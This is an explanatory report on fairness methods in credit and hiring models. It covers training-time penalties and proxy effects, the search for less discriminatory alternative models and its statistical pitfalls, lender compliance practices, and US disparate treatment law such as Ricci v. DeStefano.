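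But the final formula has no group label, so each applicant gets the average adjustment for people with the same details. Suppose postcode is the only detail that reveals anything about an applicant's group. The minimum chance of repaying needed for a loan falls to 42.5% in a postcode where 80% of applicants belong to B, and rises to about 52% in one where only 5% do. An applicant in A from the first postcode who has a 45% chance of repaying then gets a loan. An applicant in B from the second postcode who has a 51% chance is turned down, although she would have got a loan if the lender had never tried to help group B.

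Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that this is not a peculiarity of one method. In hiring, the best available trade-off between expected performance and impact ratio comes from ranking candidates by

E(Y | X = x) + λ × P(G = B | X = x)

where Y is job performance and B the minority group. The second term rewards a candidate for having details that are common in the minority group, whether or not the candidate belongs to it. Any training-time method that achieves the best trade-off has to approximate this ranking.

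Lipton and colleagues' own theorem compares training-time methods with open cut-offs. Take two rules that both approve 60% of A and 48% of B. The first uses group membership Z and approves the people in each group with the highest probability of repaying, P(Y = 1 | X, Z). The second does not use Z. Expected accuracy increases with the sum of

P(Y = 1 | X, Z) − 0.5

over everyone approved. When the number of approvals in each group is fixed, this sum is largest if the approved people are those with the highest probabilities. The second rule is therefore less accurate, unless it approves exactly the same people.

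If the other inputs reveal group membership completely and the model is flexible enough to reconstruct it, a training-time method can produce a model that in effect applies group-specific cut-offs. Lipton and colleagues see no reason for the law to treat such a model more leniently than one that applies those cut-offs explicitly. They also point out that a firm gets better results from a training-time method by adding inputs that reveal group membership, even if those inputs don't help predict the outcome.

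The theorem assumes that the firm knows the true probabilities. In practice the firm has estimates, which may be poor for a small group. The theorem also covers limits on selection rates, not every definition of fairness.

### Lipton and colleagues' experiments

In the first experiment, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring but was greater on average for women. They then applied a training-time method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the association between the protected attribute and the model's output. The method brought women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with too little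 experience to qualify before.

The second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The other details in the applications predicted gender only a little better than chance. The training-time method rejected 43 applicants whom an ordinary model accepted, including 5 women whose records resembled those of male applicants.

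The ordinary model had an impact ratio of 71.4%. The training-time method could raise this to at most 77.6%, while separate cut-offs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, a very small advantage. The methods differed more in how far they could raise the ratio, since separate cut-offs could reach about 100% if the university accepted a further loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues then repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The ratios below compare women with men or married people with unmarried people, depending on the dataset.

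| Prediction | Ordinary model | Training-time method | Separate cut-offs, same accuracy as the training-time method |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to a bank's marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departure | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer departure | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The credit card result overstates the advantage of separate cut-offs. The training-time method's accuracy fell from 82% to 74% on those data, so separate cut-offs could give up the same eight points of accuracy to close the gap. In the other four cases accuracy changed by no more than one point, so the advantage on income and employee departure is more convincing. But the researchers tested only one training-time method, and it controls the gap through an approximation. The method of Agarwal and colleagues limits the gap directly and might have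 come closer to parity.

### How far the critique goes

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, repeats the argument and adds that a training-time method could change people's incentives once in use and worsen the injustice it was meant to correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues provide more independent support. They simulated hiring based on five common measures, including a cognitive test and a structured interview, and varied the size of the group differences, the share of candidates hired and the required impact ratio.

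In about 90% of 4,320 runs, the same score from a training-time method predicted different job performance for Black and white candidates. On average the methods overpredicted the performance of Black candidates. Some of the most qualified Black candidates still lost out because their test results resembled those of white candidates. In one set of simulations, where the employer hired 30% of candidates and required an impact ratio of at least 0.70, the adjusted model rejected more than a fifth of the Black candidates whom an ordinary model would have hired. The score's correlation with job performance fell from 0.48 to 0.37 as the required ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.70.

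So the effect on individuals is real, even without an odd input such as hair length. A firm can limit the damage by excluding inputs that are irrelevant to the job or the loan, but cognitive tests and interviews are relevant and still revealed enough about race to cause damage.

The comparison with separate cut-offs matters less to a firm that can't lawfully use them. Its realistic alternative is an ordinary attribute-blind model, which also responds to proxies. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an employer whose managers rate men lower than women. A model that learns from these ratings may reward the phrase "my husband" because most people who use it are women. A penalty on group differences would reduce that reward. Training-time methods can therefore remove some arbitrary uses of proxies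 while introducing others, and the firm has to check which candidates gain and lose.

### A penalty in a hiring assessment

Rottman and colleagues, who all worked for the video interview software company HireVue, tested a penalty on 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one US organisation. Each applicant had answered four interview questions on video, but the researchers used only the transcripts. They turned these into 16,285 inputs, of which 15,517 recorded whether the applicant had used a particular word and 768 came from a language model that takes account of context. The organisation later rated the performance of the 13,518 people it hired.

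The researchers had no self-reported demographic data. A recruiting company's software estimated each applicant's sex, race and age group from the name and a still image from the video, with a reported accuracy of 99%, 87% and 91% respectively. They used these estimates in training but not as inputs to the final model, whose cost function was

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ² + β Σₖ (average score in group k − overall average score)²

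The first term is the error in predicting the performance ratings. The second keeps the weights w small, so the model does not fit chance patterns. The third is the penalty, which grows as any group's average score moves away from the overall average. It covers sex, race and age at once, and β sets its strength.

They compared this with removing inputs, an approach that hiring companies often say they use. They removed 100 inputs at a time, starting with those that contributed most to group differences relative to their influence on the predictions. The table shows results for applicants outside the training data. The differences are in standard deviations, and a negative figure means the group named first scored lower.

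| Model | Correlation with performance ratings | Black–white difference | Difference between over-40s and under-40s | Impact ratio if half of white applicants pass | Impact ratio if a tenth of white applicants pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.556 | −0.617 | −0.515 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.543 | −0.412 | −0.301 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| β = 1 | 0.521 | −0.240 | −0.168 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
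| β = 100 | 0.482 | −0.046 | −0.030 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 inputs removed | 0.418 | −0.073 | −0.037 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The two columns give approximate impact ratios for Black applicants compared with white applicants, based on the assumption that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

With a mild penalty (β = 0.3), the Black–white difference fell by a third, and the drop in correlation was small enough to be due to chance. When the penalty eliminated nearly all of the difference, the model explained 25% less of the variation in ratings, compared with 43% less when the researchers removed inputs instead. This is expected, because a penalty can reduce an input's weight a little, while removal is all or nothing. How strong a penalty an employer needs also depends on how selective it is. A penalty that gives an approximate impact ratio of 0.81 when half of white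 applicants pass gives only 0.64 when a tenth do.

The ordinary model separated Black and white applicants by 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 in the performance ratings, so some of the reduction in the gap only corrected the model's exaggeration. Beyond that point, the penalised scores overpredicted the ratings of groups with lower average ratings and underpredicted those of groups with higher ones. The overprediction for Black teachers rose from 0.13 to 0.42 standard deviations at the strongest penalty. Rottman and colleagues consider this desirable if the raters were biased, but less so if the ratings reflect real differences in performance. Their data cannot show which is true, because each rating was a single judgement of perceived quality.

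Their results also show a slight sign of the effect that Lipton and colleagues describe. One input counted slightly against applicants in the ordinary model but in their favour under a stronger penalty, because the change narrowed the group differences. The study does not report how many well-qualified Black applicants fell below the cut-off because of such changes. It is good evidence that a penalty can reduce average differences with a modest loss of performance, but it does not show whether the right people benefit.

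### Meta's advertising system

A firm can also use group estimates while a system is running, without attaching a group label to each decision. Meta does this in its Variance Reduction System, which it built after a lawsuit over housing advertisements. In June 2022 the Justice Department alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms discriminated by race, sex and other protected traits in selecting which Facebook users saw an advertisement. Under the settlement, according to the Justice Department's case summary, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time. It also stopped offering housing advertisers its "Special Ad Audience" tool, which found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers.

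An advertiser defines an eligible audience, and Meta's algorithms then decide who in that audience sees the ad. Suppose half of the eligible users are women, but the algorithms predict that men are more likely to click. Women might then make up only 35% of the people who see the ad. Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the eligible audience with the people who have seen the ad while it is running, and adjusts delivery to bring the demographics of the two groups closer together. The goal is to reduce the differences "along sex and estimated race/ethnicity" (quoted in IoT World Today, *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*). Meta introduced the system for housing ads and extended it to job and credit ads.

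The system uses totals of estimated race, so it does not need a record of each user's actual race. This gives users more privacy than separate cut-offs would. The group totals change who sees the next advertisement, so this is not audit-only use. It is closest to scoring-time use, although nobody applies an explicit rule to members of one group. The system does not affect whether a landlord, employer or lender accepts the people who respond.

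In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed on targets for reducing the differences. Marketing Dive reported that an outside firm, Guidehouse, would check compliance and that the court would settle any disputes. The Justice Department said court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system in the same form.

### Whether the methods hold up on new data

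A method that closes the gap in the training data may not close it among next year's applicants. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested this indirectly by training models on synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. The program that generates these records adds random noise to protect the people in the original data, and the noise also changes the patterns a model learns from.

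Methods that adjust decisions after fitting remained reliable under these conditions, but reweighing and constrained training were less so. The best combinations paired an accurate generator of synthetic records with an adjustment that either changes decisions by group to equalise error rates or favours the disadvantaged group in cases close to the cut-off. Both adjustments worked well for gaps in selection rates and true positive rates, but less consistently on a third measure of fairness.

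This may be because an adjustment after fitting sets only a few numbers, such as a cut-off for each group, while constrained training has to fit the whole formula to the altered data. Unfortunately for US lenders and employers, the more robust methods require each applicant's group at scoring. The benchmark also altered the data artificially, and a recession or a new marketing campaign might change a lender's applicants quite differently.

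*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) compared eight methods on tabular data and found that gains for one group came with losses for another, in contrast to earlier findings for images and text. If a lender has a fixed number of loans, 100 more approvals in B mean 100 fewer in A. A lender that can make more loans could avoid taking any away from A, but a training-time method would not do this automatically. Even if A's overall approval rate stays at 60%, the new formula may reject some people in A whom the old one approved and approve others in their place.

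## Choosing between models by their group outcomes

A lender can also narrow its approval gap without using group labels to fit or run any model. Its analysts fit many attribute-blind models, and someone with access to the labels measures each model's approval rates by group. The lender then deploys a model with a smaller gap that predicts repayment about as well as the others. This use of the labels falls between auditing and training.

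### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

Most prediction tasks have many models that are about equally accurate, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a group of ten people for whom the best achievable model makes one mistake. Ten different models can then be 90% accurate, each wrong about a different person. In a larger population, one model may wrongly reject mostly women and another mostly men, so the two approve women at different rates.

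Lenders have too little data to identify a single best model, and many models fit the data almost equally well. Which one an analyst gets can depend on the random number that starts the fitting procedure, the order of the records, or which applicants happened to be in the training set.

Suppose the lender with 10,000 applicants somehow knew that 6,000 people in A and 1,200 in B would repay. Model 1 is its current model, and its analysts have fitted three others without group labels:

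| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Impact ratio | Good borrowers rejected | Defaulters approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 840 | 0.70 | 1,920 | 360 | 77.2% |
| 2 | 4,800 | 936 | 0.78 | 1,872 | 408 | 77.2% |
| 3 | 4,700 | 940 | 0.80 | 1,920 | 360 | 77.2% |
| 4 | 4,640 | 1,044 | 0.90 | 2,008 | 492 | 75.0% |

The first three models each make 2,280 mistakes. Model 2 would probably still cost the lender money, because it approves 48 more good borrowers and 48 more defaulters than Model 1, and a default usually costs more than a repaid loan earns. Model 3 makes as many mistakes of each kind as Model 1, so switching to it would cost the lender nothing. But it approves 100 fewer people in A, which leaves some applicants worse off. Model 4 has the smallest gap but makes 220 more mistakes. Whether it is an acceptable alternative depends on how much performance a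 lender should have to give up.

### How many models to try

The simplest search is to retrain the same type of model many times and keep the one with the smallest gap. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested this on two public datasets, a US census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 and a set of German credit records. For each type of model they trained 10,000 versions, changing only the random seed or the sample of training records. They then repeatedly drew 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of people, and measured its gap on another set.

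On the income data, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average of the 100 candidates, with no significant change in performance. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the gap fell by only 0.6 to 1 point, but performance rose slightly. For logistic regression, the gap fell by 1.7 points and performance got worse. None of the changes on the German data was statistically significant, probably because the dataset is small and the gap was already narrow. Random retraining can therefore narrow the gap without hurting performance, but the improvement may be modest.

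A lender could go on retraining forever, and critics have objected that nobody has said how long a search must last. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule. If c is the cost of training one more model and b is the value the lender places on narrowing the gap by one percentage point, the lender can stop when

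expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ c ÷ b

If a model costs $500 to train and the lender values each one-point reduction in the gap at $50,000, the lender stops training once the next model would narrow the gap by 0.01 points or less on average. The lender can't know this average in advance, so the method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. The lender could show this calculation to a court.

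Hays and colleagues found that, on public credit and housing data, the gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. But the rule covers only one training procedure, so a lender can't use it to judge whether different inputs or another type of model would do better. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing types of model early, in addition to adjusting the settings of one type, because the comparison takes little extra work.

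### Calculating the smallest possible gap

Random search can find a better model but can't prove that none exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can do both, within limits. It starts from the lender's current model f₀ and looks for a model f that solves

minimise gap(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) + ε and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀) + ε

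The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of good borrowers the model rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters it approves. The allowance ε is zero unless the lender accepts slightly worse performance. Limiting both rates is stricter than requiring equal accuracy. Model 2 in the table fails this test because it approves more defaulters, while Model 3 passes.

The method searches among linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total is above a cut-off. A 0-or-1 variable for each past applicant records whether the model makes a mistake. An optimisation program divides the possible models into regions, calculates the smallest gap possible in each, and discards regions that cannot improve on the best model so far. It reports the best model it found and a lower limit on the gap. If that model's gap equals the limit, this proves that no linear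 model has a smaller gap on those data.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three public datasets and two types of current model under normal conditions, after a tightening of credit, and with a lower repayment rate. They used 60% of each dataset to train the current model, 20% for the search and 20% for a final test. The search found a model with a smaller gap in all 18 audits, though for random forests on the German data it did so only by approving more defaulters. In 14 audits, the program proved within an hour that its answer was the best possible. The gap was also smaller on the test data in 15 of the 18 audits.

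The table shows the three audits that started from a logistic regression under normal conditions. The gap is the difference between two groups' false negative rates.

| Dataset and groups | Gap on the search data | Gap on the test data | False positive rate on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US home-equity credit, short and long credit histories | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
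| German credit, men and women | 12.3% → 0.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| US income, men and women | 0.9% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 4.3% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The home-equity result is the most convincing, since most of the improvement carried over to new people and the false positive rate rose by only one point. The German alternative would be useless to a lender because it approved almost two-thirds of the defaulters in the test data. It is still included in the 15 successes because success was measured only by the gap.

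A proof that no alternative exists is also limited to linear models with the same inputs, outcome and data, so a different type of model or an additional input could still do better. The method also uses the protected attribute in training, because it minimises the gap directly. Gillis and colleagues advise lenders to treat any alternative it finds as a reason to rebuild their model, not as a model to deploy.

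### Gaps that look smaller than they are

When a lender picks the model with the smallest measured gap out of many, it tends to pick one whose measurement error happened to make the gap look smaller. On the test set of 1,600 applicants from A and 400 from B, the standard error of the gap was about 2.8 points. If the lender compared 100 models that all had a true gap of 18 points, and their errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average about 11 points. The understatement would be smaller in practice, because the lender measures all the models on the same applicants and the models agree about most of them.

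Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, named this problem after "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They used Fairlearn to train four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's selection rates, on ten splits of the data into training and test sets. On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1%, about twice that of the other three. On its most favourable split, the gap was 6.7%, the smallest of the four. A lender that reported only this split could present logistic regression as the type with the smallest gap, even though its average gap was the largest.

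The usual remedy is to keep the test set out of the search, measure only the chosen model on it, and report that figure even if it is disappointing. In the German audit, a reduction of 12.3 points on the search data shrank to 2.2 on the test data. If the lender tries more models after seeing the test result, it needs a new test set. *D-Hacking* also recommends that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run, so that outsiders can see how many models they tried.

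An untouched test set does not help if future applicants differ from past ones. When Black and colleagues trained models on data from one part of Boston and applied them to another, the gap rose from 8.7% to 30.6% for logistic regression and also grew for every other type of model. A lender that expands into a new market needs to measure the gap again there.

### Whether firms should have to search

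*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that US law should require firms to look for a less discriminatory model before they deploy one in lending, housing or employment. Its argument starts from multiplicity, the fact that different models can perform equally well. If a model has a disparate impact, an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity almost always exists, but developers are unlikely to find it by accident. Developers already compare many candidate models to improve accuracy, so they can compare disparities at the same time, whereas a rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the money to search for an alternative.

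The claimant normally has to identify the alternative, but Black and colleagues point to appeals court decisions from the 1970s in which the availability of alternatives also affected whether the employer had justified its practice. They propose that a firm must show it made a reasonable search for alternatives as part of its business justification, and that new AI regulation should require such a search too. The firm would obtain or estimate demographic data, test its model, try changes to it, adopt a suitable alternative if it found one, and document why it stopped searching. The effort required would depend on the cost, industry practice and the size of the disparity. No court had ruled on such a duty when they wrote.

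The obvious objection is that a firm can't prove no better model exists. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* answers that the firm would only have to show reasonable effort, and that algorithms are much easier to compare than other business practices because developers already measure their performance in numbers. This is a good answer, but the claim that an alternative "almost always" exists is weaker than it looks, because it only means that some arrangement of the same number of mistakes would narrow the gap between groups. A firm still has to find a formula that produces this arrangement among people whose outcomes it doesn't yet know.

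Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe four limits on such searches in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, an earlier version of their paper.

**Statistical.** A claimant can study the people to whom the firm actually applied its model, but the firm had to choose that model before they applied. With hindsight, it is easy to find a better rule. A rule that approves everyone who repaid in the old data, everyone who applied later, and no one else is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap on the new. No court would accept that rule, but a very flexible model can do something similar less obviously. The researchers therefore propose counting an alternative only if it can reasonably be expected to have similar accuracy and a significantly smaller gap on future applicants. A court has no untouched data to check this on, so it would have to consider,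 for instance, whether the claimant's model is much more complex than the firm's.

**Mathematical.** Unequal repayment rates limit how accurate a model with no gap can be. Measure performance as U = TPR − λ × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate and λ is the weight on approving defaulters. A model with no gap can then match the current one only if the current model's U is at or below

U* = 1 − min[n_A ÷ n₊, λ × n_B ÷ n₋] × (r_A − r_B)

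Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, r_A and r_B their repayment rates, and n₊ and n₋ the total numbers of repayers and defaulters. For the lender, with λ = 1, the limit is 1 − 0.714 × 0.15, or about 0.89. A perfect model would approve 75% of A and 60% of B, and equalising these approval rates with the smallest loss of U would mean approving 300 people in B who will default. Model 1 has a U of 0.60, so the limit does not prevent the lender from closing its gap. The limit would matter only for a far more accurate model than most lenders have.

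Finding the model with the smallest gap is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But a firm that knew how likely each type of applicant was to repay could efficiently find a model with a gap as close to the smallest as it liked. If the law required an alternative to be better by some minimum amount, this difficulty would be a weak defence.

**Consumer welfare.** An alternative can narrow the gap and satisfy the firm while making consumers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. Model 3 approves 60 more good borrowers in B but also 40 more who will default, and a default can damage a person's finances for years. One safeguard is to choose a low and a high value of λ whose range covers the likely interests of firms and consumers, and to require that U not fall at either value. Because U is linear in λ, it then can't fall at any value in between.

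The later version drops the welfare limit from its main text and calls the mathematical and computational limits weak. The statistical limit is the most serious of the four, and it also affects firms that search honestly. In the experiments with 100 retrained models, the random forest with the smallest gap on the evaluation data also had the smallest gap on the test data only 30 to 37% of the time. On the German data, choosing this way was about as good as picking a model at random. A firm may therefore reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing firms for that alone.

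### Claimants without access to the model

Someone who sues an employer over a large AI screening tool may be unable to train an alternative model, and the employer may withhold its model or data as trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes that claimants estimate whether a better model exists instead of building one.

The best prediction performance that models of a given size can reach at each size of gap forms a frontier. If the employer's model is well short of it, the employer could have narrowed the gap without losing performance. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how the frontier changes with model size and the amount of training data. The claimant can fit the formula by training as few as seven small models, then extrapolate to the size of the employer's model. This requires test data, a small sample of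 the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data the employer used to train it.

The idea is promising because it requires much less of both sides, but it isn't yet strong evidence in court. The formula covers only one measure of disparity, the gap in selection rates, and one measure of performance. The researchers tested it on synthetic data, where it held even when some of its assumptions were violated. An employer could still object that the extrapolation fails for its own applicants, and the claimant would have no actual model to show in reply.

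### The Upstart monitorship

In 2020, the online lender Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let an independent monitor search for an alternative to its model. The monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, tested the model's outcomes by group and looked for a version with a smaller disparity. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* presents the case as an example of a successful search.

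Upstart and the monitor disagreed about whether the alternative performed well enough to count as comparable, so finding it did not settle whether Upstart should use it. They were still at an impasse when the monitorship ended in 2024. Even when a search produces a candidate like Model 4, the lender's most important question, how much accuracy it has to give up, can remain open.

### How lenders test and search

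Banks have faced this question for years, but mostly in private. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in US consumer finance. The research team included members of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated team for checking compliance. Reviewers first look for inputs that are protected traits or close proxies, and some lenders sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. For models that affect consumers most directly, such as those that approve or price loans, reviewers then test outcomes by group, usually using BISG to estimate race.

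The searches that follow vary widely. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which the analyst removes one input, refits the model, checks the disparity and then repeats this for the next input. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works. It can miss a disparity that comes from several inputs together, and a complex model may easily reconstruct a missing input from the rest. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and, among those that perform within 1 or 2% of the best, choose the one with the smallest disparity. Others rarely test ordinary credit models because they are confident they can justify the inputs as standard.

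The business side usually decides how much performance to give up, and some lenders accept no loss. One vendor recalled modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. This is hard to defend statistically. With 2,000 test applicants, an accuracy of 77.2% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the lender can't tell whether even a much larger difference is real. Another vendor pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5% over time before they retrain it, but won't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

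Many lenders keep group data away from the people who build models. A separate compliance team holds the data and runs the tests, and at some lenders the modellers may not see the results. They learn only that they have to change the model, and one engineer described a long back-and-forth in which modellers guessed at what to fix. Several interviewees thought this could work for short scorecards but not for complex machine-learning models. Some lenders now let the modelling team test for disparities itself, after it has finished its best-performing model.

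One lender gives its modellers an automatic tool that reports a model's disparity without revealing anyone's race, and limits how often they can use it. A lawyer there said that someone who ran it 150 times could "basically snuff out" the demographic information. The limit, introduced for legal reasons, also reduces the exaggeration that comes from repeated selection. Another lender's lawyers approved an automated search that scored each finished model by its group results and then tried new inputs and settings. They were comfortable because the group labels were never used in fitting, but the labels still influenced the models because each round of results guided the next.

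The interviewees came from dozens of organisations, but none came from a small lender or a state regulator, and they may have described their employers' practices too favourably. The interviews also took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rule in 2026. This could matter a great deal, because interviewees said that regular examinations by regulators, more than the risk of lawsuits, made their employers test and search.

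## When US law treats use of the attribute as discrimination

A lender that replaces Model 1 with Model 3 approves 100 more people in group B and 100 fewer in group A. Suppose the groups are racial, and an applicant in group A who would have got a loan under Model 1 sues for disparate treatment. She argues that the lender counted approvals by race, disliked the result and switched to a model that denied her a loan. The lender replies that neither model used her race as an input, and that Model 3 applies the same formula to everyone.

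Both sides would have to argue largely by analogy from cases about promotion exams, university admissions and recruitment. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, noted that no case law yet addressed the exact point. The lender's risk rises as the attribute gets closer to the individual decision. It is lowest when the attribute is used to measure outcomes, higher when it is used to choose between models, higher again when it is used in training, and highest when it is used in scoring.

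### Government bodies and private firms

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment restricts only government bodies, such as a city fire department or a state university. When one of them classifies individuals by race, courts apply "strict scrutiny", under which the classification must serve a compelling interest and go no further than that interest requires. Private lenders and employers are instead subject to statutes, mainly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Title VII. A worker who sues for disparate treatment under Title VII must show that race or sex was either a motivating factor in an adverse decision or a "but-for" cause, meaning that the decision would have been different without it.

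The Constitution still matters to private firms because courts borrow constitutional reasoning when they interpret the statutes, and because it limits what Congress or a state may require of a firm. If a court struck down the law on disparate impact, a firm could no longer say that it changed its model to comply with that law.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 58.1% of white candidates passed, compared with 31.6% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates, so the impact ratio for Black candidates was 0.54. The city could consider only the highest scorers for each vacancy, and the ten candidates then eligible for promotion to lieutenant were all white. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. After the city threw the results out, white and Hispanic firefighters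 who had passed the exams sued.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, five to four. The majority held that the city had rejected the results because of the candidates' race, and that its good intentions did not change this. Under Title VII, an employer may reject results for that reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" to believe that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. This standard is a compromise between the two sides' positions. The majority rejected the firefighters' argument that an employer must actually be breaking disparate impact law before it can act, because it thought this would nearly end voluntary compliance. It also rejected the city's argument that a good-faith belief was enough, which it thought would encourage decisions based on race "at the slightest hint of disparate impact".

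New Haven did not meet the standard, because showing even a large disparity is only the first step in a disparate impact case. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. One alternative the city suggested was counting the oral exam for 70% of the score instead of 40%, which would have let it consider three Black candidates. The Court found no evidence that this weighting was equally valid, and added that changing the weights could well have broken Title VII's ban on adjusting scores by race.

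An impact ratio of 0.70 would therefore not be enough to justify a race-based decision by an employer. A model like Model 3 would be better evidence, because it makes as many mistakes of each kind as Model 1 and so might be the equally valid alternative that New Haven lacked. A lender would have more trouble with this defence. *Ricci* interprets only Title VII, and since 2026 the regulator has taken the view that the credit statute creates no disparate impact liability, which makes it hard to show a strong basis for fearing such liability.

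The majority viewed what the city had done before the exams much more favourably. The consultant had deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when it studied the jobs, and two of the three assessors on every oral panel were minorities. The Court praised this care and wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. But once people have competed under the announced criteria, the employer can't discard the results because of the winners' race.

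### Whether retraining a model counts as design

*Ricci*'s distinction between designing a test and discarding its results is harder to apply to a credit model than to a promotion exam held on a particular day. A credit model may score applicants every day for years, so each new version comes after one set of results and before the next.

The easiest case is a lender that compares models on old applications and then launches one. Nobody in the old data gains or loses a loan, and the lender has not yet applied any model to new applicants. This is very close to designing a test before anyone takes it. At the other extreme, an employer scores 500 applicants, sees few members of group B on the shortlist, adjusts the model and scores the same 500 people again. That is essentially what New Haven did, especially if the applicants had sat an assessment or recorded an interview.

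Most retraining falls between these two cases. The lender finds a ratio of 0.70 among last year's applicants, lets those decisions stand and uses Model 3 for applications from January onward. Kim considers this lawful. She reads *Ricci* as protecting the expectations of particular people who had relied on the city's announced plan. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbour to read them onto tape. Few people prepare for a lender's model in that way, and future applicants have no claim to be assessed under last year's formula.

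This reading is reasonable, but the opinion allows another. The U.S. Supreme Court started from the premise that the city had acted because of race. Only later did it discuss the candidates' expectations, and it said the injury arose "in part" from them. The rejected applicant in A could argue that reliance made the firefighters' injury worse but did not make the decision discriminatory. A lender can reduce this risk by setting a start date for the new model and leaving pending applications under the old one.

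### Kim's argument that much race-aware design is not discrimination

Several legal scholars, including Jason Bent, Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, had defended race-aware models as a lawful form of affirmative action. Kim thinks they were wrong to start from affirmative action, which is a justification for what would otherwise be discrimination and has demanding requirements. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court let an aluminium company reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who made up 39% of the local workforce but held 1.83% of the plant's skilled craft jobs. The Court stressed that the plan was temporary, broke down old patterns of segregation and did not unnecessarily harm white workers. A lender correcting a flaw in its model would struggle to prove anything similar.

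Kim argues that a firm needs this justification only if its use of race was discriminatory, and that often it isn't. She relies on recruitment cases such as *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which a man lost a promotion after his employer advertised the job nationally to attract a diverse pool of applicants. A federal appeals court held that having to compete against more qualified people was not a harm the law recognises. The employer had considered race when it designed the process, but not when it chose among the applicants.

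Kim argues that the same reasoning protects a firm that collects more data on an underrepresented group, drops supervisors' ratings that are lower for equally productive Black workers, or changes what its model predicts. For example, one healthcare algorithm used patients' medical costs to decide who needed extra help. Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Researchers found that predicting chronic illness instead greatly reduced the disparity, and the new predictions were about as good. Under this reasoning, white patients had no right to keep an advantage that came from a poor measure of need.

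She also argues that a rejected applicant will find it hard to prove causation. Many possible models perform about equally well, so no single "correct" model shows what the applicant would have received if the designers had ignored race. The applicant might have got the loan under some of these models and not under others.

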